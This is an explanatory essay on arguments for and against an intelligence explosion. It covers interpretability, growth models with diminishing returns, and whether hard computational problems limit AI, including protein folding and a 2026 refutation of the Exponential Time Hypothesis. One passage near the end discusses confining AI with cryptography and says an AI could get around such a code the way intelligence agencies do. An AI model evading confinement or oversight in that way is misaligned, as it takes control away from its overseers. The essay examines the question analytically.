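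However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. The translator is also a trained network, so its builders have again made something useful without fully understanding it. According to Lindsey, Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on such tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Some researchers now suspect that neural networks were never as tangled as they looked. In a well-known early image model, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many people concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas together when they run short of neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blamed flaws in that model's design and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the design,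 with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were easy to interpret.

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, found something similar in language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reported that neurons have functions that people can describe briefly and predict. Removing the weakest 92 percent of the neurons' activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

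In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a model's output, as well as what makes it active. One neuron responds to both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John" to the output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Each fact was spread over many neurons, mostly ones that represented something related to it.

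This could be the kind of simplification that Kling's reader had in mind when he mentioned Newton, but it is too early to be sure. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) replied to the Goodfire work that a good explanation has to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and suggested testing the method on gibberish and on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A label for every neuron would also be something like a complete anatomy of a bird, and researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together to find a proof.

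Understanding has clearly lagged behind building. Allen and Greaves made the somewhat stronger claim that each step would be harder than the last. But the recent work on neurons suggests that some steps in interpretability may be getting easier.

### Walsh's wider brake

Even a perfectly effective brake on brain science would only have delayed the first human-level machine, without stopping an intelligence explosion once that machine existed. In 2016 Walsh applied the brake to any problem that must be solved to raise intelligence, which made it an objection to the explosion itself. AI systems might improve continually, perhaps even exponentially, and still fall behind if those problems became harder faster. He mentioned that some people see the same thing happening in theoretical physics.

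Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and used the complexity brake only to question whether runaway growth would follow.

His version does not depend on anyone understanding the brain, so the success of trained networks does not refute it. The difficulty of interpreting networks also supports it less than one might expect, because developers have made models much more capable while understanding them poorly. Slow progress in explaining networks need not mean slow progress in improving them. For the wider brake to work, trial and error must itself become harder, for instance because each further gain takes more experiments or larger ones.

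Machines might also escape part of the original mechanism. Specialisation slows people down because nobody can master every field in a lifetime, whereas one model can learn from the literature of every field, and its copies start with the same knowledge. That would make it easier to bring specialist knowledge together, but it would not make experiments cheaper or quicker. Neither Walsh nor Allen and Greaves estimated how fast difficulty and ability rise.

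## Models of capability growing against difficulty

Writers on both sides of the debate have proposed several simple models, most of which a reader can check on a calculator. The models show which numbers matter, but they cannot measure how fast problems get harder or how fast machines get better at solving them.

### Gains that shrink with each generation

Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with successive gains of 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on, which leave intelligence about 21 percent above its starting level. Walsh works with amounts instead of percentages. He writes that if each generation improves by half as much as the last, the system will never get beyond doubling its intelligence. That is right when the first improvement is half the starting level, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on approaches 2. In general, the total improvement approaches twice the first one, so a machine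 whose first redesign made it ten times as intelligent, a gain of 9 times its starting level, would level off at 19 times that level.

Yampolskiy replied to Walsh that shrinking gains can still add up to an infinite total. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth terms sum to more than 1/2, as does each later group of four, eight, sixteen and so on, so the total eventually exceeds any number.

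The table compares three patterns that all begin with a 10 percent gain. Intelligence starts at 1.

| Generations | Every gain is 10% | Gains of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5%… | Gains of 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | 2.10 | 1.21 |

The harmonic gains and the halving gains are identical for the first two generations, so nobody could tell from that record which has a ceiling. The harmonic gains have no ceiling, but they need about 620 generations to double intelligence. Yampolskiy is right that diminishing returns don't imply a limit, but growth this slow would not be an explosion unless the generations became extremely short.

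Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how short the steps of improvement must be for a machine's capability to go to infinity in finite time. This happens exactly when the gains add up to infinity and the durations of the steps add up to a finite total. If the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, they would all fit into two years. Capability would pass every level by then even if the nth gain were only 1/n the size of the first. But if the nth generation took 1/n of a year, the durations would add up to infinity, so capability would remain finite at any finite time, however large the gains were.

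Halving is also an unusually steep decline. If each gain were 95 percent as large as the one before, a machine that began with a 10 percent gain would level off at about 7 times its original intelligence. At 99 percent, it would level off at about 17,000 times. Returns diminish and intelligence reaches a ceiling in both cases, so a sceptic has to show both that returns diminish and how fast.

### The proportionality thesis

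Chalmers rules out such shrinkage with the proportionality thesis, the premise that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, each generation can improve by at least the same percentage as the one before, which gives the constant gains in the table.

Chalmers's thesis requires only one class of systems that can keep producing better members of the same class until they reach superintelligence. He thinks it fairly unlikely that a process of small improvements would get stuck at a design that no small change can improve, because a mind can change in an enormous number of ways and a designer can also jump to a quite different design.

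He grants that diminishing returns are perhaps "the most serious structural obstacle" to an explosion, but replies that a 10 percent gain would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next gain larger than 10 percent. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that they differed relatively little in their ability as designers, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

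Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same. He thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such systems. The gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was not obviously small.

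These are good objections to the evidence for the thesis, but they don't show that it is false. As a fallback that doesn't depend on the thesis, Chalmers argues that a large increase in speed would bring some of the effects of an explosion even if intelligence rises only a little.

### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* divides the question into two parts:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

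Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose 100 researchers need a year to raise a system by one point, so its recalcitrance is 100 researcher-years per point. If the next point takes 200 researcher-years, but the improved system adds as much work as all 100 researchers do, progress continues at the same pace.

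When the system does all the work, and doubling its intelligence doubles the work it does, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level in the eighteenth month and goes to infinity at the end of it. (The figures fit an equation in which outside researchers and the system itself contribute equally at the start.)

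Bostrom uses Moore's law to justify the assumption that a better system is easier to improve. He supposes that roughly constant effort has been doubling the capacity of AI systems every 18 months. Going from 2 to 4 would then take no more effort than going from 1 to 2, although it adds twice as much capacity, so each unit of capacity would take half as much effort as before.

Thorstad replies that both parts of this supposition are wrong. The effort was not constant, since keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research effort by 2014 as in 1971. And it was hardware capacity that doubled, which is not the same as intelligence. If intelligence rose more slowly than the number of transistors while effort rose steeply, the same history suggests that recalcitrance has increased.

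Thorstad also finds Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance unconvincing. Some are plausible developments, such as engineers quickly improving the first software copy of a human brain, or a machine absorbing the whole Library of Congress or running on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these would help but sees no reason to think they would help enough, for long enough. The remaining suggestions are that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, or that a machine might pass a threshold of general reasoning and then improve itself rapidly. Thorstad thinks these merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

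So Bostrom has not shown that recalcitrance is low, though it could still be. Thorstad's conclusion depends partly on his view that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, which leaves the burden of proof with Bostrom. The history of language models partly supports both of them. Training on vast amounts of text gave machines broad abilities, as Bostrom's library example suggested it might, but this took years and a great deal of human work.

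### Setting ability against difficulty

Both parts of Bostrom's fraction can depend on how intelligent the system already is. Write I for its intelligence, and suppose that the speed of research and the difficulty of further progress each rise as a power of I:

dI/dt = I^p / I^q

The exponent p measures how strongly intelligence speeds up research, and q measures how fast difficulty rises. If p is 1, a system twice as intelligent does twice as much research. If q is 1, each further unit of intelligence takes that system twice as much research. The result depends only on the difference p − q, which acts as the single exponent that separates linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth. In the table, I starts at 1.

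| Time t | p − q = 0.5: (1 + t/2)² | p − q = 1: eᵗ | p − q = 1.5: 1/(1 − t/2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | no finite value |

Difficulty could rise equally fast in all three cases, with q fixed at 1 and only p differing, at 1.5, 2 or 2.5. Growth can also be slow when difficulty does not rise at all, as when q is 0 and p is 0.5. Allen and Greaves argued about q, which describes how quickly problems get harder, and Good argued about p, which describes how much better smarter machines are at research. Neither determines the outcome alone, because the forecast depends on the gap between them.

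When that gap is close to 1, a small error in estimating it can greatly change the predicted growth. With a gap of 0.95, intelligence reaches 6.7 at time 2, and with a gap of 1.05 it reaches 8.2, a difference that a rough measurement could easily miss. By time 10 the figures are about 3,300 and about a million, and the faster curve goes to infinity at time 20. Ord warns that real measurements of intelligence are too noisy to predict what happens when the gap is near 1.

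The gap might also change as intelligence grows. Suppose it is 1.5 until intelligence reaches 100, then falls to 0.5 with no sudden drop in the speed of growth. The singularity disappears, but at time 10 intelligence is still about 176,000 times its starting level. A brake that takes effect late may therefore make little practical difference.

Exponents describe the shape of growth, but its pace depends on how long one unit of time lasts. The computer scientist Ed Felten observed on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, that money in a savings account at 1 percent interest grows exponentially, but nobody suddenly becomes rich that way. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold.

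Economists reach a similar equation from the study of ordinary research. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed that technology, A, advances according to

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential for any β above zero.

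But if A is the efficiency of AI software, and AI systems do the research, doubling A also doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run. The total exponent on A is then 1 + λ − β, so growth is faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β. Several economists have tried to estimate whether λ is greater than β in AI research.

### Naam's squared problem

In 2014 the science fiction writer Ramez Naam gave a short numerical version of the sceptics' case. Suppose that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, so that a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work. Then a system twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a mind only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The system can do twice the team's work, which yields a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, and 1.41 is roughly 70 percent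 of the system's own level of 2. The essayist Gwern quotes this original version of the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

The example is flawed because the team, at level 1, builds a machine at level 2, but that machine, though a better designer than the team, can build only one at level 1.41. Naam corrected the figures in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the post. The machine can now design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself, which can design one 19 percent more intelligent again. Under the corrected rule, each system builds one at twice the square root of its own level. Starting with the team, the levels are 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and they approach 4, which is double the level of the first machine.

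Naam concluded in a later post that almost any difficulty that grows faster than linearly prevents a runaway. Repeating the calculation with other exponents shows how broad the term "runaway" is.

| Work needed for a mind at level I | Final level |
|---|---|
| I³ | 2.8 |
| I² | 4 |
| I^1.5 | 8 |
| I^1.1 | 2,048 |
| I | no limit |

With an exponent of 1.1, doubling the intelligence of a design takes 2.14 times as much work, slightly more than linear. Growth converges, as Naam says, but at about two thousand times the team's level, which most people would call an intelligence explosion.

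The ceiling also depends on the assumption that every generation has the same fixed period and starts from nothing. If a system can build on earlier work, reaching level I takes I² units of work in total, and each further unit of intelligence takes about 2I. A system that works at a rate of I then improves at a constant speed, so its intelligence grows linearly, without an explosion or a ceiling.

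Gwern makes the related objection that Naam's argument assumes fixed resources. A machine that earned money or persuaded investors could run on more computers. If the available computing power doubled with each generation, then even with Naam's squared difficulty the levels would grow as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as fast as if the problem were linear. But the supply of chips would have to keep doubling, which intelligence alone cannot guarantee.

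Naam also argues that companies are already far more intelligent than any one person, and that some of them work on increasing their own intelligence. Intel uses tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. This loop helped to sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant. In the equation, p − q was about 1 for the loop as a whole, including all the extra people and money Intel put into it.

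In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, a rebuttal to Naam, Hertling (2014) compares the question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several quantities that nobody knows precisely. The comparison fits Naam's squared problem well, because Naam chose the exponent as an illustration, by analogy with a method in chemistry, and had no measurement of how hard it is to design a mind.

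### Chess and logarithmic returns

Felten had data from chess, where players are rated on the Elo scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64 percent of the available game points. The ratings of the best programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, even though computer speed and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially over the same period.

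Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. A machine's skill as a designer would then rise only with the logarithm of its intelligence, and its intelligence would grow according to

dI/dt = log I

Intelligence at time T would be roughly proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line. If intelligence starts at 2, it reaches about 24 at time 10, 495 at time 100 and 7,800 at time 1,000. Felten, who has studied the theory of how computing effort relates to results, found it "very plausible" that machine design would behave like this. He added that nobody knows, and concluded only that Good was not justified in using the word "unquestionably".

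Thorstad cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found the pattern seen in chess also appears in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew at best linearly.

However, the pattern partly reflects the choice of scale. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of a player's strength, which gives the odds of winning directly. Felten accepted in a follow-up post, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), that both scales predict results equally well. Programs had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year, which is growth of about 33 percent a year on the other scale. Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone argued about AI, and because the US Chess Federation's classes of player are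 each 200 points wide. A reader replied that all we have is an order of players from worse to better, and Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess.

His equation depends even more on what a skilled designer achieves. It assumes that design skill adds a certain amount to intelligence in a given time. Suppose instead that the same skill sets the percentage by which intelligence grows:

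dI/dt = I log I

Ord gives an example of growth that outruns every exponential. If both curves start at 2, Felten's is below 6 at time 3, and Ord's has passed a million. Ord thinks such growth could arise if intelligence were measured by the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew. Progress under Moore's law, which Felten uses as an example of rapid progress, also came in percentages. Logarithmic returns to intelligence are therefore compatible with an explosion, and Felten's conclusion also requires the assumption that improvements come in absolute amounts rather than percentages.

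Any scale of chess skill has a ceiling, because no player can do better than perfect play. Felten imagined a player who makes one mistake every 100 moves, in games of 50 moves. She would play about half her games perfectly and score evenly against a perfect opponent in those, so she would take at least a quarter of the points and be no more than 200 Elo points behind. Ken Regan's research put perfect play at about 3,600 points, when the best programs were at 3,400 to 3,500. Machine design may also have a ceiling, but nobody has an estimate of how close we are to it.

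### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is the most developed reply from the other side. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its present intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky compares this process to nuclear fission and calls the return k, after the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to.

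In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It took that long only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out after a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky's example shows that the same return can produce a manageable rise or a disaster, depending on how long each cycle takes, though he doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium.

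He describes three positions:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Returns are logarithmic, so reinvestment soon adds almost nothing. If 100 units of work yield an improvement of log 100, or 4.61, reinvesting that yields log 104.61, or 4.65, and the next round changes only the third decimal place.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the economy could double in anything from a month to a year.
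- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short cycles).** A system rewrites its own software or gets access to far more hardware, and improves a great deal before anybody has to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky defends the third position with evidence from human evolution. Evolving *Homo sapiens* from *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long as evolving *Homo erectus* from the much smaller-brained *Australopithecus*. If each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. Natural selection itself did not improve along the way, so p in the equation was zero. Progress still did not stall, which suggests that q was small over that range. A designer that became more intelligent with each step should do considerably better.

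He makes a similar point about history. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could make the equivalent changes to itself. This is also a reply to Naam's example of Intel, whose engineers had better computers every year but much the same brains. Intel's feedback loop therefore lacked the step that Good's argument is about, an increase in the designer's own intelligence.

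The evolutionary evidence is indirect, and Yudkowsky calls his short version of it "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection and engineers work very differently, so what is easy for one may be hard for the other. The sample is also biased, because if our ancestors' brains had stopped improving two million years ago, nobody would be here to study the record. The evidence covers only the range below human intelligence, so Thorstad's complaint about Turing applies to it as well. Returns that held up as far as *Homo sapiens* could still fall afterwards.

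The evidence from evolution counts against the steepest versions of the brake. A sceptic who thinks each step is exponentially harder than the last has to explain why there is no sign of this in evolution, perhaps by arguing that the difficulty begins above the human level. Yudkowsky did not think he had settled the matter. He proposed that each side write down its curve for the returns on reinvestment and name the historical observations that would refute it.

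### What the numbers measure

All these models turn intelligence into something that can grow, but they do not measure the same thing.

| Model | What "intelligence" measures | What the scale has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Anything that fits our intuitive sense of intelligence | Meaningful percentages |
| Walsh | Unspecified, on some reasonable scale | Meaningful differences |
| Bostrom | A system's capability, which he links to Moore's law | Meaningful percentages |
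| Jones's equation applied to AI | The efficiency of AI software | A count of how many AI researchers the same chips can run |
| Naam | The ability to do AI research | A level 2 that takes a known multiple of the work for level 1 |
| Princeton CITP | An input like computing power, with design skill as its logarithm | A fixed unit as well as meaningful percentages |
| Yudkowsky | Performance in the real world | A way to compare successive gains |

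Felten's model depends most on the choice of unit. In the equation with p and q, changing the unit changes only the pace of growth, but Felten's model uses a logarithm, whose value depends on which level we call 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a machine that starts at exactly 1 would never improve.

Naam's model relies on an unstated assumption in its definition of intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, so a system at level 2 does twice as much research as one at level 1, and the squared difficulty is an empirical claim. On another scale, a system at level 2 might do four times as much research. This would cancel out the squared difficulty, and each generation would be twice as intelligent as the last. We therefore can't conclude anything from "designing a mind is a squared problem" until we know how much work a more intelligent designer can do.

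Some conclusions still hold when the scale changes. If we measure intelligence by the square of I, a gap of 0.5 between p and q becomes 0.75 and a gap of 1.5 becomes 1.25. Neither crosses 1, and the same is true for any other positive power. Taking logarithms changes more, since it turns exponential growth into a straight line. But a singularity stays at the same moment, as Ord shows, provided the new scale has no upper limit. A ceiling also remains a ceiling, though its height changes. Naam's final level of 4 would be 16 on a scale of squares, and whether such a machine would seem slightly or vastly cleverer than its makers depends on what it could do.

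Efficiency has the clearest unit, because we can count how many copies of a system run on the same chips. Ord warns that a model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. It may not bound everything we care about, because some problems need a better idea more than they need a million additional researchers of the same ability.

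## Whether hard computational problems limit a more intelligent machine

In the models above, the rate at which difficulty rises is an assumption. Computational complexity is the mathematical theory of how fast the time or memory needed to solve a precisely defined problem grows with its size. Some critics conclude from this theory that even a far more intelligent machine would do only slightly better than people at most of what matters.

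### Polynomial and exponential time

Theorists usually judge a method by the number of steps it takes on the worst input of size n. A method runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It runs in exponential time if each unit added to n multiplies the number of steps. For example, trying every setting of n on/off switches takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra switch doubles the number of attempts.

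The table shows the largest input that each of two computers can handle in about 17 minutes. The first runs a billion steps a second, completing a trillion steps in that time, and the second is a thousand times faster.

| Steps for an input of size n | Largest n | Largest n, thousandfold faster computer |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1 million | 32 million |
| n³ | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.618ⁿ | 57 | 71 |
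| 2ⁿ | 39 | 49 |
| 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n | 14 | 17 |

The faster computer can solve an n³ problem ten times as large as before, but a 2ⁿ problem only 10 units larger. A better method can help more than a faster computer. The 1.618ⁿ row roughly matches the running time of a 1985 method for a problem called 3-SAT, according to Cook (2026) in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Switching to that method from trying all 2ⁿ possibilities raises the limit from 39 to 57.

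3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C", can all be met at once. Each condition involves at most three variables, which can be true or false. A proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time.

Many practical problems are like this. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly. But with three billion users, the number of possible groups has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

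P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. The P versus NP question is whether any such fast method exists, and most experts think none does.

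Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can solve every case, however long it runs. The best-known example is predicting whether a given program will ever stop. If a program could always predict this correctly, a programmer could write another that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

### The argument that hardness limits AI

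In 2016, Walsh gave computational complexity as the last of his objections to a singularity. He argued that exponential improvement in machines is not enough to solve problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially, and that no improvement is enough to solve undecidable ones. He acknowledged that hardness results mostly concern worst cases and that rules of thumb often work well enough in AI, but said there are limits to how good those rules can be.

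Naam drew his examples from chemistry, where modelling molecules was still difficult even though computing power per dollar had increased by a factor of trillions since the 1950s. An exact model requires solving the Schrödinger equation, which is impractical for more than a few electrons. Approximate methods are faster but can give wrong answers. In a later post that Gwern quotes, Naam considered it "not at all unlikely" that raising intelligence was exponentially difficult too.

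Keith Adams goes further in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed. He objects that people imagine a superintelligence with unlimited power over information, although nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to prove theorems about it. Hardness has such a definition, and it applies to every computer, however good its software is. Adams finds this reassuring and suggests that we could use hard problems to confine AI systems, as cryptographers use them to stop attackers. He thinks machines will run into plenty of hard problems even if we don't deliberately confine them.

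Gwern, who rejects the argument, sets out the steps it needs:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to do belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can handle only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Handling slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

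If all five steps were true, superhuman machines would change very little. Gwern accepts this inference but thinks each step is doubtful or false.

### Gwern's replies

**Worst cases are rare.** A hardness result applies to methods that must work on every possible input. Real inputs usually have structure that a program can exploit. Gwern mentions that researchers have exactly solved a travelling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. He also quotes a report of a planning program that turned a scheduling task into a satisfiability problem, a general form of 3-SAT, with almost 20 million variables. It found a solution in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation. Trying every possibility is impractical beyond a few dozen variables.

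Undecidability is also less of an obstacle than it sounds. No method can predict the behaviour of every program, but Fortnow points out in *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025) that people generally knew how well-designed programs worked. He describes neural networks as a harder case, since we mostly have to judge them by what they do. A machine designing its successor would not need a test that works for every program, because it could choose a design that it was able to analyse or try out.

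**Nearly perfect answers are often enough.** By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one. On a route of 100,000 kilometres, that would add at most about 47 kilometres. Finding the perfect route might take far more computing, and a delivery company would gain almost nothing from it.

**An agent can change the problem.** A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor. Similarly, sorting n items only by comparing pairs requires about n log n steps, but whole numbers within a limited range can be sorted in about n steps by counting how often each one occurs. AI designers can also change the problem, because any design that works will do.

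**Two agents can face the same computational limits and still differ greatly in ability.** Complexity classes describe how the work grows as a problem gets larger, and they leave out constant factors, such as the speed of the computer or the quality of the program. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who remarked that robots could defeat humanity with better rules of thumb than ours, without solving every NP problem quickly.

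Gwern adds that efficient software and hardware might let a machine handle inputs twice or ten times as large. That is plausible for polynomial problems, but if a task takes 2ⁿ steps, going from 40 variables to 400 takes about 10¹⁰⁸ times as much computing, which no engineering could provide. This reply therefore depends on the claim in the earlier replies that few problems are exponentially hard in practice.

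**Small advantages can win contests.** The chess champion Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. Given that difference, Komodo would be expected to score 94 percent against him in single games and, if we ignore draws, to win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Likewise, a shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent could gain a great deal from routes that were 1 percent shorter.

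Brains provide another example. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person has about 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to the number of neurons, yet people, unlike cats, have transformed the planet.

These examples are good evidence about how much power a slightly better machine might have, but weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion. A chess player only has to beat an opponent, whereas a machine trying to improve itself has to solve problems that don't become easier because it is slightly ahead of its rivals.

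Even if an AI system solved hard problems no better than a person, its owners could run copies of it on every available chip. Billions of copies working at once would change the world without any new algorithm.

Gwern needs only one of these replies to be right, because the argument he rebuilt fails if any of its steps fails. The first two are the strongest, since people solve or approximate very large NP-hard problems every day. But even if the argument fails, building better AI might still be very hard for some other reason.

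The replies also weaken Adams's proposal to confine AI with cryptography. NP-hardness guarantees only that some cases are hard, whereas a code has to be hard to break almost every time, so cryptographers rely on further assumptions. Attackers can also get past a code without solving the mathematical problem it is based on. According to Gwern, the documents Edward Snowden leaked describe the US National Security Agency intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software. An AI system behind an unbreakable code could look for similar ways around it.

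### Protein folding

Naam's chemistry argument is easier to judge now because one of his examples was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists wanted to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids.

Finding how a protein folds by testing every possible shape is impractical. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and a computer that tested a trillion a second would need more than 10²⁸ years to try them all. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard even in a simplified model that places the chain on a grid.

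Yet in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments. By 2022 the company and its partners had published more than 200 million predicted structures. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's shape without solving the Schrödinger equation or searching through every possible shape. Its developers trained it on structures that biologists had already worked out. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one often has to be matched by a change in the other. Enough such clues greatly narrow the possible shapes.

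Several of Gwern's replies apply to protein folding. Natural proteins are not worst cases, because cells could hardly use a protein that took billions of years to fold. Small errors in atomic positions are usually acceptable. The developers also changed the problem from simulating physics to recognising patterns in evidence left by evolution.

The hardness proof is still correct, and nobody has a fast method that finds the best fold of every conceivable protein chain, but biologists did not need one. Protein folding is therefore a clear counterexample to the inference that a problem is out of reach because it is NP-hard.

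AlphaFold 2 is a less impressive example of intelligence overcoming difficulty by itself, because it learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining. It also does worse on proteins with few known relatives and on parts that have no fixed shape. Naam also listed simulating what a drug does inside the body, a much larger problem with no comparable collection of solved cases. The lack of data may limit progress there more than computational complexity does.

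### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

Many hardness results depend on unproven assumptions. Fortnow gave the strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture as examples in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016). He wrote that we could not be completely confident in them, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. In October 2026 AI systems refuted the hypothesis and proved the conjecture.

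In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. c may be small, but it does not shrink as the problem grows. The strong version is a similar claim about conditions with more than three variables, and it implies the ordinary one.

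Fortnow describes OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the new method takes

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where the O allows for an unspecified constant multiplier in the exponent. Such a running time is subexponential, because the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as n grows. This refutes both hypotheses. But the method still takes more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

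The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, the exponent equals n at 65,536 variables and falls to half of n only at 2²⁵⁶ variables, or about 10⁷⁷. That is within a few powers of ten of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The actual method is even less practical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the method tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any input that fits into a computer, the method is therefore no better than trying all 2ⁿ possibilities.

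It also doesn't help with many other NP-hard problems. Translating a travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT creates so many extra variables that the gain disappears, and the best known method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps in the worst case. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new method will ever beat the programs people use for such problems today. Those programs try out values, and when they reach a contradiction, they add a condition that keeps them from repeating the mistake.

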